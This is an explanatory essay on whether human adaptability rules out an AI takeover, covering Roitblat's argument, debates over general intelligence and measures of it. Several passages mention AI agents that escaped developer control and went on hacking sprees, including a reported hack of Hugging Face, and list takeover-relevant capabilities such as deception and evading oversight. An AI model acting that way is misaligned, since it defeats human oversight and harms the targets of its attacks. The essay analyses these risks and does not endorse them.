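# Does the human capacity to handle unfamiliar problems imply that AI cannot take over?

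## What is the argument that human adaptability rules out an AI takeover?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting, decisive power over humanity's future, against people's wishes and in a way people cannot reverse. Researchers disagree about whether it could happen. One argument that it could not is that people can adapt to unfamiliar problems and machines cannot, so machines will never be in a position to take control. A problem is unfamiliar if the solver has neither been taught a method for it nor encountered one in training.

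In *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, adapted from his 2020 book *Algorithms Are Not Enough*, the data scientist Herbert Roitblat writes, "There will be no robo-apocalypse." He bases this on a distinction between two kinds of problem. Machines do well on well-structured problems, such as chess, which have a stated goal, a known set of moves and a test for success. People also solve insight problems, which stay hard until the solver represents them in a different way, as when Archimedes, in the story, measured a crown's volume by the water it displaced. Roitblat expected computers to keep lagging behind people "for some time" on tasks that call for common sense or creativity.

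His later work concerns a particular sort of AI and uses a few terms that need defining. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, distinguishes narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones (playing chess, ranking search results), from general-purpose AI, which does many. The best-known general-purpose systems are built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write, translate and summarise. They learn during training, when a program repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, using examples or ratings. An AI agent pursues a goal with little or no human oversight by using tools, creating files or acting on the web.

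General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task, including tasks one was not prepared for. It comes in degrees, and general-purpose AI need not have as much of it as humans do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an AI system with the breadth of human cognitive ability, though definitions vary. Bengio and colleagues require AGI to equal or surpass people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, while Roitblat requires it to cover the full range of human problem solving.

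Roitblat (2025) returned to the subject in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, after language models had improved greatly. He lists seventeen things that people contribute when a language model solves a problem, including the training data, the layout of the network, the training task, the measures of progress, the choice of problem and the prompt (the instruction given to the model). He lists one contribution from the machine, the adjustment of parameters. He calls the human share "anthropogenic debt" and compares a model that gets the credit for an answer with a runner who drives to within a few feet of a marathon's finish line and walks across.

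One of his examples comes from medicine. Researchers compared the diagnoses of a language model working alone with those of physicians, some of whom could consult the model. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the prompt the model used when working alone. In his view, the comparison measured the skill of the person who wrote that prompt. He concludes from this kind of dependence on people that current models "cannot be autonomous, cannot escape control, and cannot be generally intelligent".

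The middle claim, that AI cannot escape human control, does not follow from the lists of human work. Most of the work they list comes before a model starts on a task, and something made entirely by people can still escape their control. People write every line of a computer worm, for example, yet it can spread much further than its author intended. By October 2026 the columnist Michael Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, was describing several episodes in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control and gone on hacking sprees, though this is far less than taking over.

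### The argument in steps

Roitblat does not lay his reasoning out as a proof. Here is what the conclusion needs if human adaptability is to support it:

1. Humans can solve unfamiliar problems of many kinds.
2. AI systems cannot.
3. AI systems will remain unable to.
4. A takeover requires the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Therefore AI cannot take over.

The first two steps closely resemble claims Roitblat makes explicitly. The fourth is roughly what he means when he links autonomy to a machine's ability to structure its own problems. The third is the hardest to find in his work, but an unqualified conclusion of "no robo-apocalypse" requires it.

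If all four steps are true, the conclusion follows, but it barely depends on step 1. If machines will never cope with unfamiliar problems and a takeover requires coping with them, then AI cannot take over, however well or badly people improvise. Human ability matters only as a reason to believe step 4, since an AI facing opponents who improvise would presumably have to improvise as well.

The move from step 2 to step 3 needs a further reason, because the failure of today's AI systems at some task doesn't show that all machines must fail at it. Suppose a good swimmer can cross a certain lake. That doesn't show whether vehicles can cross it. If the only vehicle in the village is a car, then no vehicle in the village can cross the lake, but it would be wrong to conclude that vehicles cannot cross lakes, because somebody may build a boat. "Cannot" applies only to the car in the first claim, but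 to everything that people might ever build in the second.

The strength of that further reason depends on what kind of limit causes the failure. A *limit of engineering* goes away with more computing power, better training or a better harness (the software that gives a model memory, tools and a way to act). A motorboat with too small a fuel tank has this kind of limit. A *limit of design* holds for one kind of system, but another kind could overcome it. The car won't float however big its engine is, but a boat will. A *limit in principle* would hold for every machine whatever its design, as the speed of light does for every vehicle.

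Step 3 holds without a time limit only if the obstacle is one of principle or if nobody ever finds the better design. The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue on mathematical grounds that there is a limit in principle. Roitblat makes no such claim, and writes that general intelligence in machines "may be achievable" given inventions and discoveries that nobody has yet made. According to *Why AI can’t solve unknown problems*, published by the technology site TechTalks, he had earlier told the site by email that AI's flaws came from its creators rather than from computation itself, and that he expected those flaws to shrink.

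So the limit he describes is one of design. He fairly adds that the missing inventions may never come. He also thinks that nobody can predict when they will, that progress may come in jumps, and that general intelligence may be only a small step away once the right insights have occurred. These beliefs are hard to reconcile with a promise that there will be no catastrophe, because if the decisive idea could arrive without warning, its absence today is weak evidence about the next ten years.

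### What would refute each step

Step 1 is probably safe in its modest form, which says that people sometimes solve problems nobody prepared them for. The strong form, which says that people have a general power to solve whatever comes up, is less safe. One of Roitblat's own examples of insight is the method for training neural networks with many layers. Researchers knew that such networks could handle harder problems than single-layer ones, but had no way to train them until several people, over a number of years, found one. An ability that appears in a few specialists after long effort falls short of a general human power. Evidence that people succeed on new problems only where schooling or evolution has already given them a method would refute the strong form but not the modest one.

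A single clear counterexample would refute step 2 as worded. Roitblat says current models can report solutions that people have found and written about, but could not solve an insight problem that has no known answer. An AI system that solved such a problem by finding a new way to represent it would prove him wrong.

But he also argues that we can never tell from a correct answer how the solver reached it. He says that inferring general intelligence from a high score is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, just as we can't tell from an empty cookie jar who took the cookies. This is a sound warning about tests, since a model may have memorised the answers, but it goes too far as a general defence of step 2. If no performance could ever count against step 2, then the step is about the machine's inner workings and no longer about what the machine can do, which is what people who fear a takeover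 are worried about.

Nobody can observe the whole future, so the evidence for step 3 has to be indirect. A single capable system, built at any time, would refute it. Without one, the step still loses support each time a better model or harness removes a failing that people had blamed on the nature of machines. A failing that persists through many changes of design would support it somewhat, and a sound proof would support it much more.

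A workable route to power that needs no new methods would refute step 4. An AI might use known techniques faster and on a larger scale than its opponents, or it might have human accomplices who supplied the ideas it lacked. Bengio and colleagues list capabilities that researchers consider relevant to loss of control, including deception, persuasion, evading oversight, self-replication, and planning and acting autonomously. The list does not name solving unfamiliar problems, though one entry includes reaching goals despite obstacles, which is close to it. They also report that experts disagree about what combination or level of these capabilities loss of control would require. Step 4 is therefore an open question, and treating it as obvious leaves out the hard part of the argument.

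### Adaptability as a defence

Another version of the argument has two premises. The first is that people would adapt to anything an AI did to them, and the second is that an AI cannot take over a species that keeps adapting. This version depends only on human ability, whereas the earlier one also depended on the shortcomings of machines. Someone who thinks AI will soon solve unfamiliar problems better than people do can therefore answer the four steps, but still needs an answer to this version.

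In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, recounts a study he did with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". They then tried to prove themselves wrong. They set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked whether it could do so through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They found that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but they could not rule it out. They judged that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but that a combination of engineered pathogens might come close to killing everyone, and a few hundred megatons of the most potent greenhouse gases could leave people nowhere to live.

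The result is good evidence that numbers and dispersal offer some protection against extinction, but a takeover requires much less than extinction. People could survive in their billions, adapt cleverly to new conditions and still lose any say over their future. They might even adapt to being ruled. The defensive version holds only if human adaptation would come in time and would remove an AI from power, even if the AI was adapting too. A realistic case in which the AI gained a lasting hold before people could respond, or adjusted faster than people did despite their ingenuity, would refute it.

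### Rejecting the argument is not predicting a takeover

Even if both versions of the argument fail, a takeover could still be very unlikely. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control, which they define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. The systems must be capable enough, have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and be deployed where they have the access and opportunity to do so. The four-step argument tries to rule out the first condition. If it fails, the other two must still be met, and a person may think the danger small because of how developers train AI systems or how carefully operators limit their access. Some experts in the survey find catastrophic outcomes implausible because they think monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour, which does not depend on machines being bad at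 new problems.

The direct evidence does not settle the matter either. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication in systems available up to mid-2025. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the strength and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. The studies found signs of risk, but mostly in artificial set-ups that may not carry over to real use. The review also defined loss of control broadly, as any case in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, so even a firmer judgement would not have been about takeover specifically.

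People in the AI industry trade personal estimates of p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and that "doom" means extinction to some people and something less to others. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030 but holds that AI is already doing harm.

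## Is human intelligence general?

In its strong form, the argument's first step is that people have a general ability to solve whatever problems come up. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says human intelligence isn't general at all. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calls it extremely general, though not unlimited. David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, goes further and holds that people can explain anything that has an explanation. But none of the three thinks people have an ability that machines must always lack.

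### People as specialists

LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* in December 2025 that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that humans' belief in their own generality is an illusion. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, one of his main examples was chess. A good player has to look ahead through a branching tree of moves and replies, and the brain has too little memory to explore it widely. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he adds that if human intelligence were general, a $30 gadget could not beat people at chess. People could also once make a career of filling in logarithm tables, which computers now do far better.

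LeCun and three co-authors developed the argument in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They consider two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can plan, move about, think abstractly and judge space. They reply that these are things humans happen to be good at, so it is circular to treat them as the measure of generality. The second is that a person can specialise in almost anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They reply that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, seems good at chess only because other people are worse. He is not good compared with the best programs, and a program that beats him is no longer hard to write.

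They explain this pattern by saying that evolution equipped people to survive in the physical world. Their evidence is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Tasks that people find easy, such as walking, are hard for computers, while some that people find hard, such as chess, are much easier for computers. LeCun's version is that computers could do calculus decades ago, but robots still can't do what any cat can.

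The paradox is a good reason not to judge how hard a task is by how hard it feels, but it is weaker evidence that people are specialists. Evolution might have given people excellent specialized abilities for walking and seeing, along with a slower, clumsier ability to learn almost anything else. People can learn calculus even though it didn't help their ancestors survive, which counts against the view that they can adapt only to the kinds of task evolution prepared them for.

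The chess example has a similar weakness, because it concerns how well people play, not how many kinds of things they can learn. Carlsen loses to a program that may be unable to do anything else. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this objection and say that people cannot adapt to many tasks "at a high level". Whether that is true depends on where they set the level. People fail at a great many tasks if they have to come close to the best possible machine, but they can learn an enormous range of tasks well enough to be useful.

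### The No Free Lunch theorem

LeCun also argues mathematically that a completely general intelligence can never exist, because of the "no free lunch" theorems, a family of results about learning and search. Suppose, for example, that you find three mushrooms, A, B and C, and each is either safe or poisonous. Somebody tells you about A and B, and you have to guess C. There are eight possible combinations of safe and poisonous. The table compares a rule that guesses C is the same as B with a rule that guesses the opposite.

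| A | B | C (hidden) | "Same as B" | "Opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| safe | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |

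Each rule is right in four of the eight rows, and no other rule could do better. The rows form pairs that agree about A and B and differ only about C. You have seen the same thing in both rows of a pair, so you make the same guess in both, and it is right in exactly one. The same reasoning works for any number of mushrooms, so no learner does better than a coin toss on cases it hasn't seen when its results are averaged over every possible labelling.

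The average gives all eight labellings equal weight, but in real woods, mushrooms growing together are often of one species. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that all three are alike, split evenly between all safe and all poisonous, and that the other six labellings share the remaining 10 per cent equally. The "same as B" rule is then right about 93 per cent of the time, and its opposite about 7 per cent. The first rule now does far better because it fits a regularity in the world.

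LeCun makes the related point that, by any measure of complexity, almost everything is random and only a tiny number of things are simple. That is true of the set of all possible problems. There are more than a billion ways to label thirty mushrooms, and most of them look like a string of coin tosses. But no learner could find a pattern in those, so failing to find one is not a special weakness of people. The theorem also applies equally to machines and people, so it gives neither an advantage.

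Still, every learner has to assume something about the world, and a learner whose assumptions suit some kinds of pattern may miss others. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of thing it is learning. But an assumption can be very broad, such as that similar things tend to behave alike. The theorem doesn't establish whether human assumptions are broad or narrow in a world like ours, so we have to look at what people have managed to learn.

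### Adaptability instead of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up AGI as a goal and aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure this intelligence by how fast a system acquires new skills, which is close to François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

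They expect specialised systems to do best. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, made its advance by concentrating on that one task, and they doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would predict those shapes as well. Computing power and memory are finite, and training on one task can damage performance on another. They accept that tasks with a common structure can help each other, and that a broad system might succeed by containing specialists and sending each task to the right one.

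Their proposal drops the word "general" but is hardly less demanding. A system that could learn to beat people at everything they do would satisfy many definitions of AGI, and this one would also have abilities beyond the human range. They leave it to others to decide what makes a task useful. Until someone does, nobody can say which tasks outside the human range the system must be able to learn. This is a problem for the proposal, because one of their complaints about rival definitions is that nobody can assess them.

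So part of this disagreement is about vocabulary. LeCun tells Manyika, "it's the word general that I just don't agree with." He doesn't deny that people adapt impressively within their range, and he says there is "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. But in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he argues that today's language models aren't intelligent, because real intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without prior training. He therefore accepts something like step 2 for current language models but rejects step 3. In the terms of the previous section, he thinks their limit is one of design.

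If he is right about human intelligence, people came to dominate the planet without being generally intelligent, and an AI might not need general intelligence to take over either. It might need only to adapt quickly to the kinds of task that matter for gaining power, even if it were helpless at others.

LeCun himself is not worried about human extinction, but his reasons don't depend on people being adaptable or machines being bad at unfamiliar problems. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that he blames recent incidents on poor human oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which engineers run software they want to contain. These incidents include one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable". He has also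 said that being intelligent is different from wanting to dominate.

### General but not universal

Hassabis answered LeCun on X, calling him "just plain incorrect" and accusing him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define universal intelligence as the ability to do well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis claims that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, not that people have universal intelligence. He supports this by saying that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation.

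This argument is weaker than it seems, because being able to run any program is different from being able to find the right one. An old home computer is also approximately a Turing machine if someone keeps supplying it with storage, but it learns nothing until a person writes a program that learns. Goldfeder and colleagues add that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, real people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Hassabis also says that AI foundation models, the large models on which many AI products run, are approximate Turing machines. If that makes an intelligence general, these models are general too.

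His other argument, which is better, is that it is amazing that people invented chess in the first place, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, make the same case in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface. Neither animal can do what the other does, but people have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale in machines they designed. None of our ancestors had to build a moon rocket, so the instructions can't have evolved in our genes, and people must have learned how to do it.

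Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that what matters is how much something can learn, not how much it already knows. They illustrate the difference with two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the way to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can drive to places she has never been, avoid the rush hour or even plan a street layout for another town. On this view, general intelligence relies on knowledge that a person can reuse for purposes they didn't have in mind when they learned it.

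The moon rocket is strong evidence against the idea that people can learn only what evolution prepared them for. It is weaker evidence about what any one person can do. No single engineer could have built it from nothing, and its builders depended on centuries of mathematics, metalworking and written records. We also notice the problems that people have solved more readily than the ones nobody has thought of. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise say that we feel general because we can't see our own blind spots.

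Even so, people can use tools to get around many of the blind spots they know about. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which some animals can do naturally and humans can't, but humans have built sonar for submarines. A person also designed the $30 chess gadget. This suggests that LeCun and his critics are partly measuring different things. Human intelligence looks much narrower if we count only what a brain can do unaided than if we include what people can learn to build.

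Yudkowsky and Soares agree with LeCun that human intelligence isn't universal. They admit they can't define generality formally, but think it clearly comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, couldn't play checkers. A variant of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the harder game of Go, broke records in chess, and the same algorithm did well at Atari video games. This is some evidence against the claim that specialized systems always outperform general ones, although Goldfeder and colleagues would reply that such methods still exploit what the games have in common.

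If generality comes in degrees, the fact that people have a great deal of it doesn't show how much a machine can have. Step 3 would need a reason to think that machines won't become more general than people, and human skill at building rockets and submarines isn't one.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch (2019) rejects the idea that generality comes in degrees, at least for the kind of thinking that creates explanations. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he responds to the fear that AGIs might become so good at thinking that people would be like insects to them. He argues that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can reproduce the computations of any other. He concludes that human brains can "think anything that AGIs can", limited only by speed and memory, which technology can equalise.

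Deutsch calls a mind with this reach a universal explainer. A forum post, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, quotes the passages in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that defend this idea against the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if the brain only lacks speed or memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they did for centuries with pencil and paper. If the brain lacks something that no equipment could supply, he argues, then part of the world has no explanation, and he thinks believing this is like believing in the supernatural.

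The last step isn't justified, because a thing may have an explanation that another kind of mind can grasp but humans can't. Quantum theory, for example, has an explanation that chimpanzees can't grasp. Deutsch would say that people have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not, and that there is no further threshold to cross, but Rees doubts the second claim.

The brain's ability to compute can't settle whether human intelligence is general either. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could make the necessary changes to its neurons. If so, people differ from apes in their software, and Deutsch has to show that this software can reach every explanation. In the book, he says the relevant abilities seem to have arrived in humans in one jump, and he "tentatively" assumes they can't exist separately. One commenter on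 the forum post objects that computing isn't the same as understanding. With an endless notebook and unlimited time, a person could work out an enormous number by following rules and still not understand the result.

Patel also asks whether people with very low literacy could explain quantum computing. More than a fifth of Americans, he says, score at the lowest level on a national literacy survey and can't do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch says they could, unless their brains are damaged. They would first have to learn a whole intellectual culture, and they might not want to, just as a man he knows of would like to speak Mandarin but will never put in the work. Patel counters that identical twins who grow up apart have very similar IQ scores. Deutsch replies that an unmeasured feature of their upbringing could explain this.

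This makes his claim very hard to refute. When someone fails to understand something, he can always say that the person lacked time, equipment, background or the wish to learn. He may be right, but an ability that people would have under better conditions is of limited use in an emergency. In his own account of prehistory, for example, people had the ability to innovate for hundreds of thousands of years but almost never used it, because their cultures suppressed new ideas.

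Suppose, though, that Deutsch is right and universality is all or nothing. Then a machine without it could never do what people do, however good it was at chess or conversation, but one with it would have exactly our reach and could also be faster or have more memory. Even if two minds can each find the answer to every move the other makes, one that needs a year will lose to one that needs an hour. Deutsch replies that the same technology will speed up human thought as well. Patel doubts that brains are so easy to expand. The timing matters because engineers can move a program to a faster computer in an afternoon, while nobody yet knows how to move a person's mind to faster hardware.

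Deutsch expects machines to reach general intelligence in a single jump from something much less powerful. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his answer to a test from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Deutsch would accept that a future model had general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it.

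He is also hopeful because he thinks creativity suffers when someone forces it to serve a single obsession, so an AGI bent on one goal would be worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. His evidence is the long stagnation of prehistory, but those cultures discouraged new ideas of every kind. A mind with a fixed goal may still be free to invent any means of reaching it. The physicists of the Manhattan Project had the single objective of building an atomic bomb, and they solved many new problems on the way.

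Deutsch writes that AGIs "could be very dangerous—exactly as humans are". To avoid what he calls the robot apocalypse, he would give them full human rights and raise them as members of an open society. His plan is meant to let people live safely with minds that could do whatever people can, including seize power.

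## How is general intelligence defined and measured?

LeCun, Hassabis and Deutsch disagree about human intelligence partly because they mean different things by "general". Claims about machines have the same problem. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test.

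Researchers have proposed definitions of general intelligence that are precise enough to test such claims. Some measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, the ability that the argument about takeover depends on. Others mostly measure how many kinds of task a system can already do.

### Every environment a computer could simulate

The most abstract definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would work for people, animals and machines, so they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.

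In one of their examples, somebody tosses two 50-cent coins and a player guesses how many heads will come up. A player who guesses right keeps the coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, guessing none or two may pay better. Nobody tells the player about the bias, so a good player has to notice it and change tactics.

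The formula extends this to every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is an environment, and Σ means adding up the results for all of them.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
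- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. It halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can.

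The weights are unequal because nobody can spread equal weights over infinitely many environments. Equal weights would also be a bad idea, since in the mushroom example every learner then did no better than a coin toss. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth, an answer that would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

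To see the effect of the weights, suppose that only three environments exist: two guessing games with complexities of 5 and 6 bits, and chess with 15. (Real chess would need far more.) A program that plays perfect chess but gets no reward in the guessing games scores 1/32,768. A modest learner that collects half the reward in each guessing game and loses every game of chess scores 1/64 + 1/128, which is 768 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that only records which action has led to reward after which observation. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it.

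Nobody can calculate the full sum. To know an environment's complexity, you would have to show that no shorter program describes it. You could run all the shorter programs to check, but some never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which ones. This is the halting problem, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists it as one of the measure's two major limitations. Researchers can approximate the measure, as in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), but the original is unsuitable for testing real systems directly.

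The weights are also open to dispute, because they depend on program length, which varies with the programming language. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times smaller. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of language "highly nontrivial". *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that the simplest problems get a very high weight. An agent could score close to the maximum by mastering trivial games, even if it failed at anything as complicated as running a company.

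This definition suits the question about unfamiliar problems well, because the agent has to work out for itself what kind of environment it is in. But we can't use it to determine whether step 2 is true, since nobody can calculate the score of GPT-6 Astra or of a person.

### How efficiently a system learns

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to putting every kind of mind on one absolute scale. He thinks anyone measuring intelligence must state which tasks the measure covers, and he chooses tasks that matter to people. He also separates intelligence from skill. Developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough examples, and the resulting program may be very poor at every other task.

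He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Each task contributes roughly this much to a system's score:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet averages this over the ways the training might go, and then over all the tasks. Value is how much importance the tester attaches to the task, and skill is the level that counts as solving it. The other three terms, like Legg and Hutter's measure, use the idea of a shortest program.

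Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of a good solution that the learner can't get from its starting knowledge and the simplest rule that fits the training examples. Suppose a learner is given two points on a line, −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A learner that remembered both points and gave the new one the label of its nearest neighbour would have been right.

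Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before training began. Experience is the relevant new information that training offers, also measured relative to the length of the solution. Chollet counts a hundred lessons against a slow learner that needs them all, but only ten against a fast learner that needs ten, even if its training then repeats the same material.

Suppose two learners reach the same score on the same task, one after 10 examples and the other after 10,000. Both started with a tenth of the solution, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5, and each example offers information worth 0.04 of the solution. The fast learner's experience is 10 × 0.04 = 0.4, so the last part of the formula comes to 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The slow learner takes in so little from each example that the same information is still new to it at the next one, so its experience is 10,000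 × 0.04 = 400 and the result is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 400), or about 0.00125. The two would get equal marks on an ordinary test, but on Chollet's measure the fast learner is about 800 times as intelligent, at least on this task.

A third learner might need no examples because its programmers had written the solution into it. The generalisation difficulty would then be zero, so the learner would score zero however well it performed.

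Language models are hard to place between these cases. A model may solve a puzzle after ten examples in a prompt, but its training text may also have contained thousands of similar puzzles, and those count too. Chollet accepts that measuring all of a system's prior knowledge would generally be impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. For comparisons with people, he would limit tests to what psychologists think we are born with, such as the expectation that objects don't vanish and a sense of small numbers. He designed his ARC puzzles on this principle.

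Chollet's exact formula can't be calculated, for the same reason that Legg and Hutter's can't. He offers it as a guide for designing tests and doesn't claim it is the one true definition. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), the speaker who answers the questions doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

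Chollet's measure comes closest to the ability that machines lack according to step 2. Even so, a machine with a low score could be dangerous, because the learner that needed 10,000 examples ended up with the same skill as the one that needed ten. If a machine can practise in a simulation, 10,000 attempts may take an afternoon. Needing many attempts is a much greater handicap when mistakes have serious consequences or attract attention, and an AI that had to fail repeatedly before it learned to seize power would give people plenty of warning. Chollet mentions that a measure could also include efficiency in time and risk, but he leaves them out of his formula.

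### Ten abilities from human psychology

Psychologists have studied human intelligence for more than a century, but according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have argued about general intelligence mostly without referring to that research. A central finding in psychology is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the factor common to these tests *g*. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory puts *g* at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it and dozens of narrower ones at the bottom.

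*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to machines. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It leaves out physical abilities such as touch and movement, and tests ten mental abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. The table shows how two OpenAI models scored.

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
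|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Just over half of GPT-5's points come from the first three rows, where a vast amount of training text helps most. For retrieving what it had learned, it earned four out of six points for fluency and none out of four for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. GPT-5 could state more facts than any human being, but like someone with amnesia, it couldn't retain anything new, and it scored zero for long-term memory storage. That part tests whether a model can recall, for example, the name of someone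 the user met yesterday or the items on a shopping list.

Researchers call this pattern a jagged profile, meaning ability far above the human level at some tasks and below it at others that look easier. It can be hard to notice because developers work around the gaps. For instance, they may feed a model all its earlier notes and conversations each time it starts work. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". In 2025 they argued that feeding a model its history in this way was expensive and would fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

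The 57 per cent score is for a model from 2025, and no comparable score seems to exist for 2026 models. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relied on those scores.

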